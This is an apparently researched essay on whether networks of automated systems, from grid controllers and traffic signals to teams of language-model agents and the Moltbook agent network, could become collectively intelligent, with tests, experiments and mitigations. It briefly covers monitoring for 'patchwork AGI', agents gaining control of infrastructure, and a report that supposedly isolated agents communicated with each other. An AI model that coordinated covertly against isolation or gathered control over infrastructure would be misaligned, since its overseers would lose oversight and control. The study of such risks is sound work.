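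Safeguards work best against the failures their designers expected. The automatic disconnection of customers in Spain and Portugal in 2025 was designed for power shortages and could not stop a blackout that began with high voltage. Holding firms responsible can also be difficult. In Virginia in 2024, each data centre protected its own computers as its owner intended, so it is hard to say which of them a regulator should have penalised for the combined loss.

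### What a scenario can and cannot establish

The 2024 event in Virginia also shows why scenarios are useful. Anyone who had put together that power lines repeatedly try to reconnect and that some data centres count voltage dips could have described the event in advance, without knowing how likely it was. The planners could then have checked how many data centres used such counters.

A long chain of plausible steps can still be very unlikely. Darius and colleagues give no probabilities for the seven steps to their blackout. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 21% chance. At 50% per step, the chance would be below 1%. Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. But this chain is only one of many possible paths to a blackout, so even a very low probability for it would not show that blackouts caused by interacting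 software are rare.

The reports draw on the same few incidents, so their number is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. The Flash Crash appears in Darius and colleagues' study, Hammond and colleagues' classification, and an essay on AI agents by three researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the classification and funded the essay, so the two are not entirely independent.

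The story can also become more dramatic as writers repeat it. Hammond and colleagues write that the market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and note that later studies did not blame high-frequency trading programs for starting the crash. In the SIPRI essay, the crash "cost" about $1 trillion. Some investors did lose money, but prices recovered so quickly that the permanent losses were far less than $1 trillion.

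The 2010 crash is weak evidence of how the agents in the SIPRI essay would behave, because those agents are built on language models and the trading programs involved in the crash were single-purpose systems.

Some scenario exercises ask the people involved what they would do. The Bank of England has run stress exercises in several rounds to examine how financial firms behave as they learn of one another's actions. These exercises can reveal that many firms are counting on the same buyers, which no single firm could discover from its own plans. But they cover only the shock that the organisers imagined, and firms may act differently when real money is at stake.

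## What it would take for such a network to be intelligent

The scenarios and the real incidents all describe networks that fail. An intelligent network would also have to succeed at something, and an investigator could look for that success with three tests. The problem-solving test checks whether the network can solve problems that no member can solve, across many subjects. The steering test checks whether it keeps moving towards an outcome when something disturbs it. The joint-information test checks whether the parts together carry information that they don't carry separately.

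A network could pass one test and fail another. Hammond and colleagues make a similar distinction between emergent capabilities and emergent goals. A group can have a goal it lacks the ability to achieve, or an ability that serves no goal.

### Solving problems that no member can solve

Suppose ten programs can each solve a different five out of 100 problems. If someone adds a switchboard that sends each problem to the right program, the network solves 50. This is useful, but the programs could already solve those 50 individually. The network passes the problem-solving test only if it also solves problems from the other 50 that cover many subjects.

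To run the test, an investigator would give the same problems to each member alone and to the whole network, without human help. Each member would get as much time and computing power as the whole network used, because otherwise the network might win just by doing more work.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a team of AI agents that would count as intelligent in one subject, financial analysis. One agent plans a report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then writes the report, which none of the four could have produced alone.

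Drivers who each look for a faster route collectively settle on the solution to one mathematical problem. An engineer could in principle use traffic to solve other problems of the same type, but this would be hard, because the engineer would have to translate each problem into roads and travel times and then read the answer from traffic counts. Most of the intelligence would be the engineer's. We could credit the network with it only if the network used the answer itself.

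### Steering towards an outcome

A network that returns to normal after a disturbance may be no more purposeful than a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. If someone puts a wall in its way, the ball stops at the wall. An investigator therefore needs a stricter standard than recovery.

Philosophers have long discussed when a group, such as a company, is an agent in its own right. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit and says an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) calls List's account the most systematic recent one of collective agency.

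Coordination alone doesn't meet List's conditions. When workers go on strike, they achieve something jointly, but the agents are still the individual workers. A firm is different because economists explain its behaviour best by treating the firm itself as pursuing profit. List's practical criterion, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Firms and animals meet this criterion, but volcanoes and the atmosphere don't.

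*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this into an experiment. It defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Similarly, a program that stops learning after training usually isn't an agent by this definition, but the training process that produced it is.

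Engineers keep adjusting infrastructure, so a grid that seems to learn from its blackouts over ten years may only reflect what its staff learned. To test the automated network alone, an investigator would identify the outcome it seems to pursue, block its usual route to that outcome, and see whether it finds another before anyone changes its settings. The investigator would then change what its actions do, as with the rewired heater. Nobody would do this to a working grid, so the evidence would have to come from simulations or from accidents that happened to block the usual route.

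A group can have a goal that none of its members has. Some learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor's only goal is to get high scores from the critic, and the critic's only goal is to predict rewards accurately. Neither has the goal of obtaining rewards, yet the pair behaves as if it does. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves for a simple one-step version that modelling the pair as a single reward-seeking agent correctly predicts what it will do, including after someone changes parts of the system. But engineers designed the two parts to work together, so the example doesn't show that a group could come to have its own goal by accident.

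Whether a group acts as a single agent can depend on the rules that connect its members. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The citizens were equally capable under each of the three voting rules tested. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with a baseline that assumed no change, this model reduced the prediction error by 89% when the country chose the median vote, and by 95% under a voting system designed to make honest voting worthwhile. When the country followed one citizen picked at random, the model did 9% worse than the baseline.

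Jørgensen and colleagues also proved a theorem relevant to hand-written controllers. If each part's rule stays the same however the rest of the system changes, and the description of the whole keeps every distinction in the information that the group acts on, then the group can't be an agent except in a trivial sense. Anything is trivially an agent if its "goal" rates all outcomes equally. If all four systems in the imagined city have fixed rules, they can still surprise everybody, but they can't form a collective agent under these conditions. Jørgensen and colleagues call the theorem, which doesn't cover controllers that keep learning, a first example of what a fuller theory might prove.

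Even a group that passes the steering test may not be very intelligent. The drivers in Braess's example behave like one agent that wants to minimise a certain total, and an observer could use that goal to predict the traffic quite well, even after changes to the roads. Yet pursuing that goal can make the drivers' trips longer. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) sets a higher standard by also requiring an agent to model the outcomes of its actions. Each driver may model the outcome of their own trip, but nothing in the group models how the drivers' choices affect the total.

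### Information in the joint state

Suppose two home batteries share a cable, and each is equally likely to be charging or discharging, independently of the other. The cable is overloaded if both charge or both discharge, but if one charges while the other discharges, the flows cancel out. Knowing the state of one battery doesn't help predict an overload, because the chance is 50% either way, but knowing the states of both is enough to tell whether the cable is overloaded.

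Researchers measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The extra information in the joint state is

information from both − information from A − information from B.

For the overload, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Now suppose both batteries follow the same price, so they always do the same thing, and we want to know which way the power is flowing. We can tell from either battery alone, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. A negative number means the parts mostly duplicate one another.

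An investigator could compare forecasts of a real network's next state. One model would use records from all the controllers, and the others would use one controller each. If the joint model predicted much better than any combination of the separate forecasts, the joint state would carry information beyond what the controllers provide separately. Collecting enough data would be difficult, because 30 controllers with two settings each have more than a billion possible joint states.

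Two batteries on a cable can pass this test, so passing is weak evidence of intelligence. It is better evidence of unpredictability, because the owner of one battery can't foresee the overload however carefully they study their own machine. Failing is more informative, because a network whose parts all duplicate one another has no more information to work with than a single part does.

None of the three tests can detect whether the network is conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be the network. A company can pursue profit and change its plans without having any feelings beyond those of its staff. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2016) accepts that group agents exist but tentatively argues that they are not conscious. He draws on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to a particular kind of joint information. Other theories link consciousness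 to something else, so even a clear result on the joint-information test would not settle whether the network is conscious.

### The case for collective intelligence

A network of narrow parts need not be narrow itself, and the simplest argument for this is that there are precedents. Gharbawi points out that a brain is intelligent even though no single neuron is. Ant colonies build nests and find food in ways that no ant could plan.

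They don't show that such networks usually become intelligent. A liver also has billions of cells that exchange chemical signals, but it can't solve problems outside its job.

Markets are a closer comparison because they connect strangers who have no common plan. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them use it without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know about the mine. Software can respond to prices in the same way. If a power station fails and electricity becomes expensive, a cold store that cuts its cooling helps with the shortage, even though its controller has no information about the failure.

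Hayek showed that a network can solve a problem for which no member has all the information. The problem is large, but it is always how to divide scarce goods among competing uses. The people and firms in the network also supply most of the intelligence, since someone has to work out how to make the product with less tin.

Tomašev and colleagues extend the argument to many subjects with the idea of "patchwork AGI". In their account, AI agents with different skills and tools pass tasks to one another. An agent that can't do a job finds one that can, or splits the job into smaller parts. Specialized agents remain in use because businesses won't pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper one is good enough. A better system for assigning tasks could suddenly make the whole network more capable.

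They also suggest how to recognise a patchwork AGI, which could appear gradually and without anyone noticing.

| Proposed sign | How someone could look for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The network routinely solves tasks that no member can, across many kinds of thinking | Test members and teams on the same tasks | There is no agreed point at which the range is wide enough |
| The best teams complete harder and harder tasks | Track the most difficult tasks completed | The members may have improved, with no change in the teamwork |
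| New partnerships between agents produce new kinds of ability | Record who worked together and what they achieved | What counts as a new kind of ability is a matter of judgement |
| Stable groups form that exchange a lot of data | Map the messages between agents | A bank and a stock exchange fit this description too |

The first sign is nearly the same as the problem-solving test and deserves the most weight. The map of messages would be easiest to automate but could only show where to look. Tomašev and colleagues also want monitors to watch for a sudden jump in problem-solving, especially if the agents are gathering resources and coordinating more closely at the same time.

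Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its agents set the goals and hired human experts only for narrow jobs. This exception should be applied carefully, because a person hired for a "narrow" job may solve the hard part of the problem.

Patchwork AGI depends on agents that can describe a task, judge which other agent could do it and use the result. A traffic-signal timer can do none of these things. Connecting it to a stock-ordering program would give each a new input but no way to ask the other for help. The patchwork argument therefore supports collective intelligence in networks of general-purpose agents much better than in the single-purpose systems that now run infrastructure.

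### The case against it in infrastructure

Brains and ant colonies owe their abilities to more than the connections between their parts. Colonies that found food efficiently produced more new colonies, so natural selection favored habits in ants that helped the whole colony. Natural selection shaped brains too, and each brain also learns during its lifetime. Even human teamwork may depend on evolved abilities. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account of how people came to align their intentions.

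No comparable process has shaped the four systems in the imagined city. The trading program's owner rewards it for profit, and the signal controller's designers adjust it to reduce delays. Neither system gets feedback on how well power, food, traffic and finance work together. A helpful combination could still arise by chance, but nothing would preserve or improve it. This is the most serious objection to the collective-intelligence claim, because even moderately broad intelligence seems to need a great many such improvements.

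Another objection is that little information passes between sectors. Suppose the only link from the power grid to a supermarket is a price with 1,000 possible levels, published every quarter-hour. Each price carries at most 10 bits, so the supermarket's software receives no more than 960 bits a day, less than one full text message. That is enough to signal when to cut the cooling but not to explain an unfamiliar problem. Limited information doesn't rule out collective intelligence, since ants get little from a scent trail either. But ants inherit rules for using the trail well, and nobody has programmed traffic signals to interpret power prices.

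Operators also remove joint behaviour when they notice it. TenneT tried to stop the swings that battery owners caused, and AWS engineers fixed the conflict between their address updaters. Operators notice harmful behaviour first, so a harmless pattern could last for years. If a pattern proved useful, someone would probably rebuild it on purpose, and it would no longer be accidental.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether the internet might one day "wake up", as Vinge had suggested. He noted the objection that machine intelligence is hard enough to build deliberately, so it would be incredible for it to appear by itself. He thought it more plausible that people would spend many years improving search engines, data formats, software agents and the protocols that connect them, until only one ingredient was missing. When someone added it, the web could become superintelligent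 very quickly.

In Bostrom's version, the process is much less accidental, which answers the objection. Thousands of engineers would have done the hard work, even if none of them intended the final result. He concluded that this path merges with the ordinary development of AI. Traffic lights and refrigerators would matter mainly as equipment that such an intelligence could use.

### Selection by profit and the arrival of general agents

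A defender of the collective-intelligence claim can reply that infrastructure does have something like natural selection. Firms whose systems work well with others make money and expand, while regulators ban arrangements that cause disasters. Gharbawi expects distributed AI systems to evolve this way, with useful behaviour spreading and obsolete behaviour fading.

This is partly right, but the pressure acts mostly on individual firms. A trading firm can profit from a price jump that spoils a supermarket's food. Regulators do consider wider effects, though usually within one sector. Natural selection also acted on countless colonies, whereas a country usually has one power grid, which doesn't reproduce. Both profit and regulation reward a grid for delivering cheap, reliable power, so even very effective selection would tend to produce a better grid rather than one that could also design medicines.

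A single company could supply the missing feedback by training several systems together, as Long and colleagues did in their simulated supply chain. But a company that did this across sectors would be building a collective system on purpose, and that system would still be limited to the tasks it was trained for.

The second reply is that general-purpose agents may replace the single-purpose systems. If the supermarket's ordering software became an agent that could read a grid operator's warning and ask a haulier to change a delivery, the links between systems would carry far more information. Tomašev and colleagues expect the number of connections to depend on the cost of deploying agents. If standard protocols reduced that cost to almost nothing, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

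*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes fully automated corporations made of AI agents that each have general intelligence. Such groups might be designed, or might form through markets for AI services. The paper suggests that their collective intelligence could grow with the number of agents and how much they interact, given enough computing power. This is a conjecture, and it needn't hold, since adding members to a committee doesn't always make the committee more intelligent.

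Early evidence suggests that such agents can at least organise themselves. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) analyses a group of AI agents that coordinated through a message board. They developed conventions, recognised roles and gave instructions in the name of a common interest. An agent's original task was no longer enough to explain what it did. One agent looked like the leader, but it did not create the group's project alone. The paper notes that philosophers usually require much more than coordination before they call a group an agent.

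This second reply is stronger, but it changes the claim. If every part is already a general-purpose agent, general intelligence is present from the start and doesn't have to emerge from the network. Tomašev and colleagues based part of their case on the limits of single agents, most of which could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single agents improve, fewer problems require a network. The danger may then be that capable agents gain control of infrastructure, even if the infrastructure itself never becomes intelligent.

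### The tests applied to a battery fleet

Suppose a company controls 500 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each and has promised the grid operator 1.5 megawatts. Its software switches on 300 of them. When 60 of these lose their internet connection and stop, the software measures the shortfall and switches on 60 others. The fleet has reached the same result by different means, so it passes part of the steering test.

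The fleet's software doesn't adapt when its actions have a different effect. Suppose a faulty update reverses the commands, so that batteries told to discharge start charging. The software measures a shortfall, sends the command to more batteries and makes the shortfall worse. It continues until an engineer steps in, like the thermostat with the rewired heater. A program that kept learning might detect that the commands were reversed, and by Kenton and colleagues' definition the fleet would then be an agent. But the fleet would still be one program controlling 500 batteries, rather than a collective that formed by accident.

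Fleets with different owners, like the volunteers on the Dutch grid, have no shared target. If 60 of their batteries stop, the others respond only when the published imbalance changes. The grid still returns to balance, but mainly because TenneT activates reserves for that purpose.

The result of the joint-information test depends on the question. When all the batteries follow one price, you can tell from any one of them what the rest are doing. But each has a different amount of energy left, so working out how long the fleet can keep going requires data from all of them. The company's software simply adds up the figures. On the problem-solving test, 500 batteries can deliver more power than one, but they can't solve any other kind of problem.

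### The tests applied to a trading market

A share market does better on the problem-solving test because its prices combine news about harvests, elections and new drugs. However, its only output is prices. A falling share price may signal that a drug company is in trouble, but the market can't find out why the company's drug failed. Human traders and journalists also supply much of the information behind the price.

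The market also seems to steer toward equal prices, but each trader's wish for profit explains this behavior. If a share costs more on one exchange than on another, traders buy it on the cheaper exchange and sell it on the other until the prices match. If one route between the exchanges closes, they find another. By List's standard, there is no need to suppose that the market itself wants equal prices, so it is more like the striking workers than like a firm.

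A market's result on the joint-information test shows both the strengths and limits of prices. Suppose a company has bid for ten contracts, its share will pay €10 for each one it has won, and each of ten traders knows the outcome of a different contract. If the company had an even chance of winning each contract, the share starts at €50. A trader with good news now values it at €55, and one with bad news at €45. If seven have good news, buyers outnumber sellers and the price rises. By watching the trading, everyone can get closer to the true value of €70 without telling one another what they know.

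Now suppose the share will pay €100 if exactly one of two contracts was won, and nothing otherwise. One trader knows whether the first contract was won, and another knows whether the second was. Either way, the chance of a payment still looks like 50% to each of them, so neither has a reason to buy or sell and the price stays at €50. If they could talk, they would know whether the share was worth €100 or nothing.

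## Experiments on groups of AI systems

Psychologists measured the intelligence of human groups well before anyone tested groups of machines for it. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, so a single score can summarise much of a person's performance. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) adapted the method of individual intelligence tests to find out whether the same is true of groups.

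In the first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks. One common factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next largest for only 18%. A group's score on the common factor predicted how well it played checkers against a computer, but its members' individual intelligence scores did not. A second study, of 152 groups, gave similar results.

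Across both studies, the correlation between a group's score and its members' average intelligence was only 0.15. Groups scored higher if their members were good at judging emotions from people's eyes and shared speaking turns more equally.

Other psychologists disputed this. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found the evidence for a common factor weak. A 2021 analysis of 1,356 groups supported the factor again, but Woolley was one of its authors. Groups seem to differ in general ability, but how much of this comes from their members appears unsettled.

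Even if the factor is real, it doesn't show that working together helps. The method compares groups with one another, so the factor could appear even if every group did worse than its best member. The method also requires many groups that can all attempt the same varied tasks, and power grid controllers can't do tasks such as brainstorming. Experiments on machines therefore need a different comparison, such as with the same controllers trained separately.

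### Traffic signals that train together

Traffic signals suit this comparison because a researcher can train them either way in a simulator and then give them identical traffic. An early example is Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, who simulated 30 signals in Monaco at peak hour. Each signal had its own learning program, which received traffic measurements from neighbouring junctions and the neighbours' latest policies, meaning how likely each was to choose each setting of its lights. Its reward also depended on other junctions, with less weight on distant ones:

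reward = own score + 0.75 × (scores one junction away) + 0.75² × (scores two junctions away) + …

A signal could therefore lose reward by sending its queued traffic to a neighboring signal. The average delay per trip was 114 seconds, compared with 165 for signals that the researchers called independent and 144 for a simple rule that gave green to the busiest approaches.

The "independent" signals were only partly independent, because each also received its neighbours' measurements and learned from the score of the whole network. They lacked only the neighbours' policies and the distance weighting, so the 31% reduction in delay measures the value of those two additions, not the difference between joint training and no contact. Delays kept building up under both the "independent" signals and the simple rule. Chu and colleagues suggest that in both cases upstream junctions each maximised their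 own flow and together jammed the centre.

Newer controllers have reduced travel times further. *CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tests one on simulated networks in three cities. All the signals in a network use the same trained policy, and each receives measurements from up to four neighbours. The reward penalises queues on the roads leading out of a junction as well as those leading in. Since a road out of one junction leads into the next, each signal's reward depends directly on its neighbours' queues. During training, the program that evaluates a signal's choices also receives the neighbours' choices.

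| Simulated network | Fixed timings | Hand-written adaptive rule | Best earlier learned controller | CoordLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, 12 signals, heaviest traffic | 346 | 274 | 218 | 199 |
| Hangzhou, 16 signals, heavier traffic | 359 | 349 | 272 | 251 |
| New York, 196 signals, lighter traffic | 1,507 | 1,180 | 772 | 748 |
| New York, 196 signals, heavier traffic | 1,660 | 1,536 | 1,107 | 1,039 |

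In the lighter New York traffic, CoordLight halved the average travel time compared with fixed signals, but part of that gain came simply from measuring traffic. Travel times were only 3% shorter than with the best earlier learned controller, which also trained neighbouring signals to cooperate. In Hangzhou, CoordLight did better than a basic version whose signals learned independently.

Ault and Sharon, in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), object that transport researchers have not tested the simulator as rigorously as the more established SUMO, and that there is little support for the claim that the simulator's Manhattan network represents real traffic.

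*A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison, run in SUMO on an invented grid of 21 signals. In the separate version, each signal learned only from its own queues and exchanged no information with the others. In the joint versions, signals in the same region shared a trained program, information about the region's traffic and part of their reward. The joint versions did consistently better over a wide range of traffic.

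### Coordination without a shared reward

In these three studies, the signals coordinated because their training rewarded it. The researchers included the neighbours' queues in each signal's score, either directly or through a regional total. This is very different from coordination that nobody intended.

Some evidence suggests that traffic signals can work adequately without a shared reward. *Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Applied to Multi-intersection Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2022) tested nine general learning methods and several made for traffic on road networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt. Independent learners generally did better than methods designed to coordinate. Only the independent methods settled on a stable policy in the larger Ingolstadt network, where junctions can be far apart and so affect each other less. No method beat fixed timings on a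 corridor in Cologne with closely spaced junctions, where coordination should matter most. Two of the coordinating methods failed everywhere, probably because the researchers mostly used default settings.

The best candidate for unplanned coordination comes from *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026). On a simulated road with 13 junctions 700 metres apart, the share of cars that never had to stop suggested that the signals had formed a green wave, in which each light turns green as a group of cars arrives from the previous junction. In related tests on three junctions, signals without information about the whole corridor performed only slightly worse than those with more information.

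Traffic signals can coordinate without exchanging messages or being rewarded for helping their neighbours, because the cars can carry the necessary information between them. At 50 km/h, a group of cars takes about 50 seconds to cover the 700 metres from one signal to the next. If each signal learns to clear its own queue quickly, it will tend to turn green about 50 seconds after the one before it.

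Hand-written rules can use the same approach. Max-pressure control, the adaptive rule in the table, favours movements with long queues behind them and short queues ahead, so a signal holds cars back when the next road is full. According to *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026), this accounts for some of the interaction between neighbouring signals even though each one is controlled independently.

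A green wave is a joint achievement, and engineers have long designed such waves on purpose. But it solves only one traffic problem, so it is weak support for the collective-intelligence claim. It arises because a signal that clears its own queue usually helps the next signal. If clearing that queue blocked a neighbouring signal instead, the same training could produce a jam.

Whether jointly trained signals count as a group is also debatable. *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025) argues that signal control is basically a task for one agent, and that dividing it among many adds needless complexity. Where one city owns every signal, a jointly trained network looks much like a single controller operating many lights.

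### A guessing game for language models

Researchers have a better chance of finding collective problem-solving in general-purpose agents, because these can work on more than one kind of task. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether a group of such agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of the language model GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents didn't know one another's guesses or how many agents there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

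Identical agents often fail at this game. If the target is 437 and all ten agents always make the same guess, the total is a multiple of ten and can never be right. If they all add 10 after the feedback "too low", the total jumps by 100 and can overshoot. Battery controllers overshoot for much the same reason when they all respond to one published imbalance. To reach the target, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

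Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a personality and life story, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of the measures was a version of the joint-information test:

score = information in the group's current error about its next error − the sum of the information in each agent's guess about that next error.

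A positive score means the total helps predict what happens next in a way that the separate guesses don't. Such a score can also arise by chance, particularly in short games, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled records. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept that agent's pattern of guesses but broke any alignment with the other agents.

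The typical score was above zero under all three sets of instructions, after corrections for chance and for trends over time. But only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so the test could not reliably identify one coordinated group, which would be a serious problem for an investigator with only one power grid to study.

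The instructions changed how the agents coordinated. When the agents had only the rules, or had personalities but no instruction to think about others, the guesses of any three agents contained almost no information about the group's next error. Adding that instruction to the personalities made the guesses clearly more informative. The agents with both also developed the most distinct roles, with some regularly guessing higher than others.

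Yet the groups' overall success rate did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Success was more likely when agents both duplicated some information and contributed some of their own, but neither was enough alone. Riedl estimated that the third set of instructions helped indirectly by increasing coordination, although this result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold.

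As Riedl points out, the game can't show that a group is better than one agent. A single agent that chose the total itself could find any number from 1 to 1,000 in at most ten guesses by halving the remaining range each time. Larger groups did worse in preliminary tests, where each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%. Among the other models, a small version of Llama rarely escaped the swings, and Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about conflicting feedback.

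Experiments like this depend on keeping the agents apart. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

### Teams against single agents

Many studies report that teams of language models outperform a single one, but a team usually does more computing. If four agents each write 1,000 words of reasoning, the fair comparison is with one agent that writes 4,000. Tran and Kiela (2026) made this comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require linking several facts, such as "What is the population of the town where this film's director was born?" With equal amounts of reasoning, single agents consistently matched or beat the teams.

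Tran and Kiela's explanation starts from a theorem in information theory, which states that processing a message can't add information about its source. If one agent reads ten pages and sends another a summary, the summary can't add information about those pages and may omit something important. A single agent that reads everything and uses it well therefore has an advantage over a team. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team can use more computation.

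Whether a team does better than a single agent also depends on the task. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team under matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse. The financial result supports Tomašev and colleagues' example of a team that is intelligent in one subject, but the planning result shows that this advantage doesn't extend to all subjects.

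Whether several agents do better than one can depend on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. With Gemini-3, splitting the work into smaller goals for several agents was clearly better than letting one agent work through it, but it was worse with GPT-5 and two versions of Claude 4.5. Single agents were especially efficient when computing was limited. On some larger programs, a team kept improving its files over hundreds of calls to the model, although *WybeCoder* describes this evidence as anecdotal.

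Teams of general-purpose agents sometimes solve more problems than one agent can with the same resources. The advantage depends on dividing the work well, and in these experiments a researcher set up the team to do that.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in January 2026, is far less organised. Agents can post, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as the largest public society of its kind, with more than two million registered agents and no human users.

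Moltbook's independence from people is doubtful. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the company Wiz on a security flaw, whose title describes Moltbook as "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". A striking post may therefore be a person's work, and even a genuine agent follows its owner's instructions.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the number of interactions grew with the number of agents at a rate similar to that in human networks. But on several measures of how the connections were arranged, Moltbook was at or beyond the edge of the human range. Its best-connected agents, for instance, mostly interacted with poorly connected ones. The pattern also differed from that in randomised versions of the network, so differences in how active the agents were could not fully explain it.

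A non-random pattern doesn't necessarily indicate cooperation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that short chains of connections, which are typical of human societies, can also arise in networks that aren't meaningfully social. It offers two interpretations of Moltbook. The agents may be producing a "thin simulacrum of human online behavior" with no sustained exchange, or they may be social in ways that differ sharply from human conversation.

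*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) summarises an earlier study, which found that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a much more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems. Votes could in principle help a group find good answers, but their concentration doesn't show whether the most upvoted posts were good.

None of these results shows a collective gain. Only something like the problem-solving test could reveal one. Two million agents exchanging posts form a large network, but their number alone is no better a sign of intelligence than the number of switches in Clarke's telephone exchanges.

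### What carries over to infrastructure

Language-model agents have advantages that infrastructure controllers lack. They share a language and have broad skills, so one can explain an unfamiliar problem to another without joint training, and the other may be able to help. They are also often copies of the same model, so they can predict each other more easily. By contrast, a signal timer produces a sequence of red and green lights, and a bidding program produces prices and quantities. A language-model team's success at financial analysis is therefore almost no evidence of what those two could do together.

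The guessing game's main difficulty carries over to infrastructure more easily because it doesn't depend on language. It arises when participants receive a common signal, respond to it in similar ways and don't know what the others are doing. Volunteers who respond to the Dutch grid's published imbalance are nearly in that position.

Tran and Kiela's finding that language models gain little from working together applies when one agent can read everything the team can, so it does not imply that simpler systems would gain even less. In a city, the grid operator has the voltage readings, the supermarket has the temperatures of its cold stores, and no program has both. A network of such systems could hold more information than any one member, which might give it an advantage over any single controller. The network would still need a way to combine that information.

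Joint training helps traffic signals coordinate, but it relies on a common owner or at least a common score. Systems in different sectors have neither, so they could coordinate only if each system, in pursuing its own objective, happened to help the others, as the signals in the green wave did.

A direct test would train controllers from two or more sectors together in one simulation, each for its own reward, and compare them with identical controllers trained separately. There seems to be no published experiment that does this and also tests the combined system on problems outside the individual controllers' jobs.

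## Ways to limit harmful interaction

Even an unintelligent network can cause problems, and people can make them less likely without understanding the whole network. The Virginia data centres strained the grid because so many disconnected within the same few seconds. If they had disconnected over ten minutes, operators would have had time to reduce generation.

### Spreading responses in time

Britain's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require this kind of spreading for electric-car chargers. By default, a charger must wait a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts charging or changes its power. It picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also let someone raise the maximum remotely to 30 minutes. The owner can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply while the charger is providing a fast response service to the grid.

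National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), which the start-up Sygensys wrote for Britain's grid operator, shows why it matters to delay chargers by random amounts. The operator's scenarios put 12 to 26 million electric vehicles on British roads in 2035. If 2% of their 7-kilowatt chargers switched on together, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts. A ten-minute random delay would turn that jump into a rise of 170 to 360 megawatts a minute, and a 30-minute delay would reduce the rise to about 60 to 120 megawatts a minute. The report warns that larger numbers of chargers could still cause very steep rises. Sygensys has an interest in this warning because it develops products to solve such problems, but the arithmetic is sound. In Energy Innovation Basecamp's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?*, Britain's network companies also expect to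 need another solution as charging grows.

A short delay slows the rise in demand but hardly lowers the peak. Suppose a car needs 50 minutes to recharge after a day's driving. If all the cars in a street start within ten minutes of one another, they will all be charging at once for the next 40 minutes. If their starts are spread evenly over four hours, only about a fifth are charging at any moment.

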